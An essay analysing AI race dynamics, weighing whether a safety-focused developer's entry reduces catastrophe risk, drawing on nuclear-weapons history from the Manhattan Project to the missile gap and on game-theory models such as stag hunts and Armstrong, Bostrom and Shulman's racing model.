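This reply is more convincing about whether AI would arrive than about when. In 2019 very few groups were willing to bet heavily on large language models, so losing one could have delayed progress for a long time. Anthropic's founders had a better case in 2021, because GPT-3 had shown what scale could do. But *Core views* credits members of the founding team with leading the GPT-3 project and working out how predictably models improve with scale, and then gives rapid progress as a reason for Anthropic's work.

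### How much extra competition cancels the benefit?

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 15 per cent if a careful developer builds powerful AI first and 30 per cent if a rival does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it enters and has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk falls to

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%

Now suppose that the added competition makes everyone hurry, which raises both risks by a quarter, to 18.75 and 37.5 per cent. The total is then

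0.4 × 18.75% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 30%

and the benefit is gone.

More generally, let r be the risk if the careful developer is first, R the risk if a rival is, and p the careful developer's chance of being first. Entry helps only if competition raises the risks by a smaller fraction than

p(R − r) / (R − p(R − r))

With the numbers above, this limit is 25 per cent. If the careful developer has only a 20 per cent chance of finishing first, the limit falls to about 11 per cent, so a fairly small increase in haste would make the developer's entry harmful.

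The calculation leaves out the developer's influence on rivals, which could matter more than its chance of winning. Suppose the developer has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing first, and its entry still raises every risk by a quarter. Entering would leave the overall risk unchanged if the developer's example also cut the rival's risk from 30 to 25 per cent before that increase. If it could set the same example without leading, while adding less to the race, it would do better not to lead.

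The calculation also leaves out the risk from developers who finish later. Suppose the careful developer finishes first, but a rival then builds a system with half the risk it would have carried if it had come first. The combined risk is nearly 28 per cent instead of 15. Even if the careful developer's entry added no competition, it would then reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point instead of six. To do much good, the careful developer would have to use its head start to protect people from later systems or help governments control them. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and the benefit of finishing first depends heavily on whether he is right.

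### Will the careful developer stay careful?

The careful developer's risk must still be 15 per cent when it finishes, which may be many years after it starts. If commercial pressure has raised that risk to 25 per cent by then, the developer's entry reduces the total risk only from 30 to 28 per cent, and competition that raises the risks by a little over 7 per cent would cancel the benefit.

OpenAI's history shows why people worry about this. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. A mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but when OpenAI restructured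 in 2025, it also gave up its limit on investors' returns, which was meant to keep it from chasing profit without restraint.

Anthropic is under similar pressure. In 2023 it justified releasing Claude by pointing out how little it would add to what the public already had. In November 2026, by contrast, Amodei wrote about the company's "commercial lead". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft application to sell shares to the public while calling for the industry to slow down. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is also supposed to hold it to that mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

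Outsiders can't easily tell how careful a company is. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. In a passage in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check in detail whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But after the November essay, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were giving evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

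If embedded evaluators get full access, they will also weaken one of the original reasons for founding Anthropic. Safety researchers would have less need to build their own frontier models if they could study other companies' models from the inside, though they would still depend on those companies for access.

Without good checks, anybody who starts an AI company can claim to be the careful one, and may sincerely believe it. If two founders each think their own company would carry a 15 per cent risk and the other's a 30 per cent risk, both will start companies, even though at least one of them is wrong.

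### Does anyone have the right to take the risk?

Some people think it is wrong to help build such a technology even if doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe. A company that cuts that risk from 30 to 24 per cent is still taking part in a project that might kill people who never agreed to it. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes wrong at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Someone who would refuse a torturer's job even if a replacement were waiting could refuse this work for the same reason.

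Defenders of Anthropic argue that when everyone's survival is at stake, people should do whatever makes survival most likely. Its critics reply that a firm rule against racing towards extinction would save more lives in practice, because people who stand to make a fortune are bad at judging when they deserve an exception.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Its defenders expect the other companies to carry on. Its critics think the public, and many of those companies' employees, would be shocked if a successful company shut down to avoid causing a catastrophe. Williams thought George was too obscure for his refusal to influence anyone, but Anthropic is well known. Its withdrawal would probably have some effect, although the remaining companies would gain its customers and could hire its staff.

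Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, rather than being fixed, and that good choices can make it very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects success, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. *Core views* acknowledged the second problem in 2023, warning that a world in which AI cannot be made safe might look just like one in which safety is easy, until somebody has built very powerful systems.

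### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in a 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and wanted the United States and its allies to reach it before China. He argued that they could use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety, but would have to rush if they were only a few months ahead.

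To create that lead, Amodei proposed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which might slow those states down for a few years. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, with laws and industry standards to restrain the race among their own companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. In it, Amodei called for democracies to form a coalition that shared chips among its members, kept them from its adversaries, and gradually admitted other countries that met its standards.

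A government that wants to use a lead for safety has an advantage over a company, because it can order all the developers in its territory to slow down. But it has to be willing to do so, and Amodei complained in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, replied to this argument in a 2024 essay, "The Hopium Wars". He argued that it makes no difference which country wins if the winner cannot control what it has built, and that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, which could still develop AI that people can control. Each government would be acting in its own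 interest, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it. Once both had such standards, they would have good reason to press other countries to adopt them.

Tegmark's argument is strong only if both governments believe in the danger. The case for a lead is stronger if the remaining safety problems would take a year or two to solve than if they would take decades.

Amodei has become somewhat more supportive of slowing AI development. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight slowdown. By September he was calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its chip controls.

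In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes how the two governments responded to the proposal. President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. A lead that Americans regard as time for safety work can look to China like a bid for dominance, which gives it another reason to speed up.

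In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make that worry manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to a pause mainly because of China or also because he believes companies like his can make AI safe while they continue to build it.

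## What did the American lead in nuclear weapons achieve?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to lead in AI partly so that they have time to make it safe. The United States once had such a lead in nuclear weapons. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union became the second country to test one in August 1949. The United States then tested a hydrogen bomb three years before the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared that somebody worse would build it, and enough records are now open to check whether they were right.

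### The race with Germany

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in Britain, realised that a neutron might set off an atomic reaction that released more neutrons, starting a chain reaction that gave off an enormous amount of energy. He saw that this could power a weapon, and he transferred his patent application to the British navy to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other person who had the idea in the next six years, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

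The secret became much harder to keep after December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Within about a week of the news becoming public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Its second paper, in April 1939, showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a nuclear project.

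Szilard had more success in the United States, where he persuaded Fermi to hold back his results on graphite, which can slow neutrons down so that a reactor works. This may have hampered the Germans, who measured graphite wrongly, rejected it, and came to depend on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists had published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it, so secrecy doesn't fully explain their mistake. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

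Szilard wanted both secrecy and an American bomb because he was afraid of a German one. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt asking for government support. For three years the American programme remained small and badly run. British scientists sent a report showing that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. The government made a major commitment only in September 1942, when it put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of the war the American programme had cost $1.83 billion.

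Germany had already given up on building an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) dates the decision to June 1942 and gives three reasons for it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. A small reactor programme continued until 1945 but never achieved a chain reaction.

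The Americans therefore spent nearly all of the money after Germany had given up on building a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that there was no German bomb. The Americans might have learned this sooner if they had looked harder, and Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the programme they feared.

### Rotblat leaves

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, the Soviets were losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. When Rotblat learned at the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him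 as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they were staying to find out whether the bomb would work. They said the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but were worried about their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

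Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not influence others. But secrecy explains only part of what happened, because after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, everyone at Los Alamos knew there was no German bomb to deter. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached President Harry Truman. In *Linkpost*, a review of a study of such failures, Langosco (2022) accepts that scientists who want influence must understand the institutions they work in, but is not convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

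The scientists had good reasons to start. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Even Belfield, who calls the race a mistake, thinks they were arguably right to start, given what they knew. But they failed to reconsider when the facts changed. A developer who joins a race for a good reason may keep racing after that reason has gone, because by then people have careers at stake, rivals to beat and an experiment to finish.

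It is harder to say when the bomb would have arrived without them. Belfield thinks they may have brought it forward by a decade, since any government would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that it would have come only several years later, and probably in more than one country. This seems likely if the Cold War had still broken out, but even a short delay could have mattered. Belfield points out that Joseph Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors might have been easier to negotiate with over control of the bomb.

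### How the monopoly ended

In September 1944 two senior government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They were almost exactly right, but few officials believed them. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. In a 1948 magazine article he called the contrast between Soviet and American industry an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation", according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

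Spies had been helping the Soviet Union since before the monopoly began. Ord reports that in 1943 Soviet scientists learned through espionage of plutonium, the material in the first bomb they tested. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, later passed on details of the American design. But the Soviet Union still had to build the mines, reactors and factories, and by one historian's estimate it spent more than the Americans had. Historians commonly think the spies saved it a year or two.

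The Americans also gave away a great deal openly. Before Hiroshima, no government could be sure that a bomb was possible at an affordable cost. Afterwards everyone knew, and Stalin launched a crash programme that month. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project. Groves wanted it partly to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Zaidi and Dafoe call the report especially helpful to the Soviet project, whereas Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what the spies had said. The Americans removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

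In general, a leader who wants to keep others behind has difficulty doing so because others learn from its success that the goal is worth the money and roughly how to reach it. ChatGPT seems to have had a similar effect on Google and on Chinese investors.

### The plan to give up the bomb

Some officials wanted to use the monopoly to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan written by Oppenheimer and other consultants. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from making bombs in secret. The United Nations would therefore set up an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel from the authority. The authority would spread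 its plants among several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher, insisting on swift punishment for violators that the Soviet Union could not veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would keep making bombs in the meantime. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb.

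The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The American ambassador in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was a way to avoid the basic issue, which he said was inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In December the UN commission on atomic energy approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

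Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before he decided whether to continue negotiating. But destroying the American bombs first would have left the United States unprotected if the Soviet Union cheated.

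One reading of this failure is that the United States wasted its chance. *Sharing the Atom Bomb (2020)* argues that an agreement might well have been possible if Truman had followed Acheson and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, who favoured cooperation with the Soviet Union. The way the United States conducted the talks gives this reading some support. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says that officials never considered concessions on the main proposal. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, soon after Baruch had presented the plan.

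In the second reading, Stalin would never have accepted the Baruch Plan. He had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors, whose findings could have shown American bombers where to aim. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. This was less of a concession than it sounds, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

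Zaidi and Dafoe favour the second reading. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. They think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, though different circumstances might have, for example if Stalin had died in 1945.

The evidence against Stalin is strong, but Gromyko said he refused because he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Each leader expected the other to keep or build the bomb, and each was right. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, so the Baruch Plan was a poor test of whether Stalin would have accepted a fair offer. If there was a real chance of agreement, it came in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks before the bomb was built. They did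 not, and Stalin learned about it from his spies. We have no good evidence that he would have responded well to Bohr's approach, but trying it would have risked little, since he already knew about the project.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 started a new argument, over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. Edward Teller and other physicists wanted an all-out effort to build one. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

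In October the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. It expected the bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles. Adding more cheap fuel would make a larger explosion, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power. Nobody could use it on military targets alone. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They thought American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if it did build one, the American atomic stockpile would be enough to retaliate.

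The other two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed a pledge by all countries not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because the committee believed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it and that other countries would probably detect a test. Neither side would have had to open its laboratories, which avoided the main problem with the Baruch Plan.

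The advisers opposed the Super, but not nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they recommended making atomic weapons available for the battlefield and studying how to produce more bomb material. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer testified at a 1954 hearing that the advisers had told the commission their opposition to the Super could not be "unqualified and permanent".

Supporters of the Super thought it would be reckless to rely on Soviet restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Even if American atomic bombs could destroy enough Soviet cities in retaliation, a Soviet monopoly on the Super might frighten allies and make the Soviet Union bolder. Building the Super unnecessarily would waste money and perhaps speed up an arms race, but if the United States failed to build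 one and the Soviet Union succeeded, the mistake might be impossible to correct. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would continue. According to later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the device was far too big for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and it tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

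Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked on the American hydrogen bomb but argued in the 1970s that delaying it would have carried little risk for the United States. The 1953 Soviet bomb yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of an ordinary fission bomb that the Americans had tested the year before. York thought that if the United States had started work only after the 1953 test, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or not much later. Meanwhile it would have had far more atomic bombs. In his view, waiting would also have given the United States a chance to avoid the hydrogen bomb altogether.

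York was probably right about what the United States would have lost by holding back, but he knew how long the Soviet Union had taken to build the weapon. The advisers misjudged this. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce a Super within a decade, but the Russians took six years. There was also probably little chance of avoiding the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, had joined the work in 1948, before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on.

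However, York's argument holds even without Soviet goodwill. A leader can safely wait if it can catch up quickly after a rival succeeds first, and if the rival could not do irreparable harm in the meantime. The United States met both conditions because it had atomic bombs. A developer who believes that the first superintelligence would immediately give its owner control of the world cannot make the same argument, so whether the argument applies to superintelligence depends largely on whether that belief is true.

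### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November a secret American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". According to Belfield, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

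Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, where he and his colleagues thought they were trying to save the world. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, and didn't join the generous pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. In 1961 he learned from new intelligence that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". An official estimate that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far below earlier forecasts.

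Belfield thinks this imaginary gap brought forward the build-up of missiles by about five years, and suggests that it also worsened relations between the two countries. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, humiliated Khrushchev by publicly revealing that the United States was ahead. Belfield treats the test of the largest bomb in history nine days later as part of the response. This can't be right, because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. But Khrushchev may well have had American superiority in mind when he sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

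Belfield concludes that people who think they are in a race should first make sure that they are. He worries that AI safety researchers will one day support a crash programme to build AGI because they fear a Chinese one that doesn't exist. He also warns them to be wary when officials demand secrecy. Secrecy hid the truth about the German bomb and the Soviet missiles from people who might have objected. He thinks scientists should not give up their power too easily, because governments cannot run such programmes without them.

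One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, and that even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly justified a great deal of effort to prevent it. Belfield largely agreed, but replied that the programmes did not stop when better information arrived. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had concentrated on cases where people overestimated a rival, although he also mentions that the Americans underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake was more common.

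Both mistaken estimates suited the people who made them. Groves, who wanted the United States to keep its bomb, believed that the Soviet Union was far behind. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had lower estimates. Good intelligence would have cost very little compared with the weapons. People should be especially suspicious of estimates from anyone whose budget depends on them.

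AI companies clearly compete with one another, since they sell rival products. It is uncertain whether another government is secretly making an all-out effort, and whether rivals would continue if the leader stopped. Belfield's question is useful for both uncertainties.

### What the lead was worth

During the monopoly, American officials hoped the bomb would give them power over Stalin. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a tough line at first, but became more willing to consider international control when he found that the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no atomic bomb. The American monopoly may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe, but American military officials generally thought the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war anyway.

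The Americans also could not easily use their lead to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Some generals, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. They add that the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response, and that the American public was tired of war. Aschenbrenner's argument may have the same problem, because a lead that looks overwhelming can be hard to turn into control over a large country.

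It still mattered who had the lead. Hitler would almost certainly have used a monopoly more brutally than Truman did, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it could have done so without fear of atomic retaliation. But it did use the bomb on two Japanese cities. Many of the scientists had joined the project to deter Germany, but like the researchers behind OpenAI's early lead, they had little say over what happened next.

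A private AI developer would have even less power in some respects, since it can't sign a treaty or send inspectors abroad. The American government could keep its bombs for itself, whereas a company has to sell access to its models to pay for new ones. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI development is easier to enter than nuclear weapons development was and that its risks are harder to see, so a leader would have more trouble keeping others out or persuading them to agree on limits.

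Two other differences favour the case for a careful AI developer. A conscientious designer might make an AI system less dangerous, which was not true of the atomic bomb, so even a short lead could do good if rivals copy the leader's safety methods. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. An AI lead might therefore be worth more than the American nuclear lead was, but the leader would also be more tempted to keep it and so less likely to slow down.

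## Do models show that a lead makes AI development safer?

Researchers can't rerun the Cold War with a longer American lead or a less suspicious Stalin, but they can change such conditions one at a time in models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. These models help researchers find out which assumptions a conclusion depends on. They can't predict what AI developers will do, because whoever writes a model decides what the players want and know.

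### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. If both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

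In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and otherwise hunt a hare. The two laboratories that each feared being the only one without a weapon were in a stag hunt. They were in a prisoner's dilemma once building alone became the best outcome for each.

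Grace uses a simple game to show that competition may not make dangerous AI inevitable. People who say it does usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where players need somebody to enforce an agreement. In a stag hunt, players only need enough confidence in each other.

Two players each have 10 units of wealth and can build a powerful AI at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it takes the other's 10. But if either player builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose 10 instead. A lone builder pays 1 and is then equally likely to gain or lose 10, so it loses 1 on average. The other player loses 10 either way. If both build, neither takes the other's wealth, but each pays 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 6.

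| Your average result | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so this is a stag hunt. But holding back takes a lot of trust. If the chance that the other will build is x, a player expects to lose 10x by holding back and 1 + 5x by building, so a player should hold back only if x is below 20 per cent.

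The kind of game depends on the risk of disaster, q. A lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 20q, which is positive if q is below 45 per cent, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If another player is building anyway, building is the better choice as long as q is below 90 per cent. Above that, nobody has a reason to build. Grace made up the payoffs and points out that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If a disaster took 100 from each player's payoff instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only if q were below about 8 per cent, but the 90 per cent threshold would stay the same.

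Carlsmith makes a similar argument about two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. If your country rushes and the other doesn't, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and your country leads the world if humanity survives. If the other country gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and that country leads if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and the world order that follows is somewhere between those two outcomes.

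Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, your own order 1, the other country's order v, and the shared order halfway between the last two. If the other country holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth

0.9 × (1 + v)/2

which is larger if v is more than 1/9. You should therefore answer restraint with restraint even if you think the other country's order would be only an eighth as good as yours. If the other country rushes, holding back is worth just 0.4v. Rushing with an even chance of being first is worth 0.25 + 0.2v, which is more for any v up to 1. So there are again two equilibria, unless two rushed projects are much more dangerous than one. If v is 0.9, for example, you should hold back even against a country that rushes if the combined risk is above about 62 per cent.

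These results depend on disputed figures. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 40 per cent, v would have to be more than two thirds. A government that thought its own rushed project carried a 10 per cent risk would rush regardless, as long as it preferred its own order. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement.

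### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which one team is ahead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

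A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Winning that way is worth s − D to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to overtake if s is more than D/e, so the leader's safety settles at

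s = D/e

or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. The second team could win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. The second team could then win with a safety of 0.3, but it would be no better off than if it let the leader win.

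So in this model a lead makes AI safer, and a lead twice as long allows twice as much safety. But it makes no difference who leads, because every team cares equally about disaster and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The model supports having a large lead, but it doesn't test whether a careful developer should be the one to build it.

The second team's enmity is what limits the leader's safety. A developer that would be happy to see another team succeed could therefore do a lot of good by being second, since the leader would not need to skimp on safety to stay ahead of it. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI would have had this effect if the other project had believed it.

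New entrants tend to make things worse because they shorten the average lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the overall risk of disaster is then

n/(n + 1)

or 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five. The third team raises the risk by an eighth, and a careful developer thinking of entering would have to make up for an increase of this kind. An entrant that turns out to be far behind the leaders does no harm, however, and one that is far ahead of everybody may increase the lead.

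Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk more than reducing the number of teams. Removing one of three teams lowers the risk from 75 to 67 per cent, but halving the enmity among all three lowers it to 53 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The risk also falls if skill matters more than cutting corners, because the gaps between teams are then larger. Doubling the range of capabilities has the same effect as halving enmity.

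Their most surprising result is that the risk can be higher when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows anything about either team's capability, the risk is 50 per cent instead of 67. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut in safety could win it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers know much more now, which by this reasoning makes the race more dangerous.

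The model leaves out most of what a leader might do with its lead. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't negotiate, pause or respond to the others. The race ends with the first powerful AI, so the leader never has to deal with a careless rival that finishes later. A disaster is also never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates completely, so no team quits out of fear.

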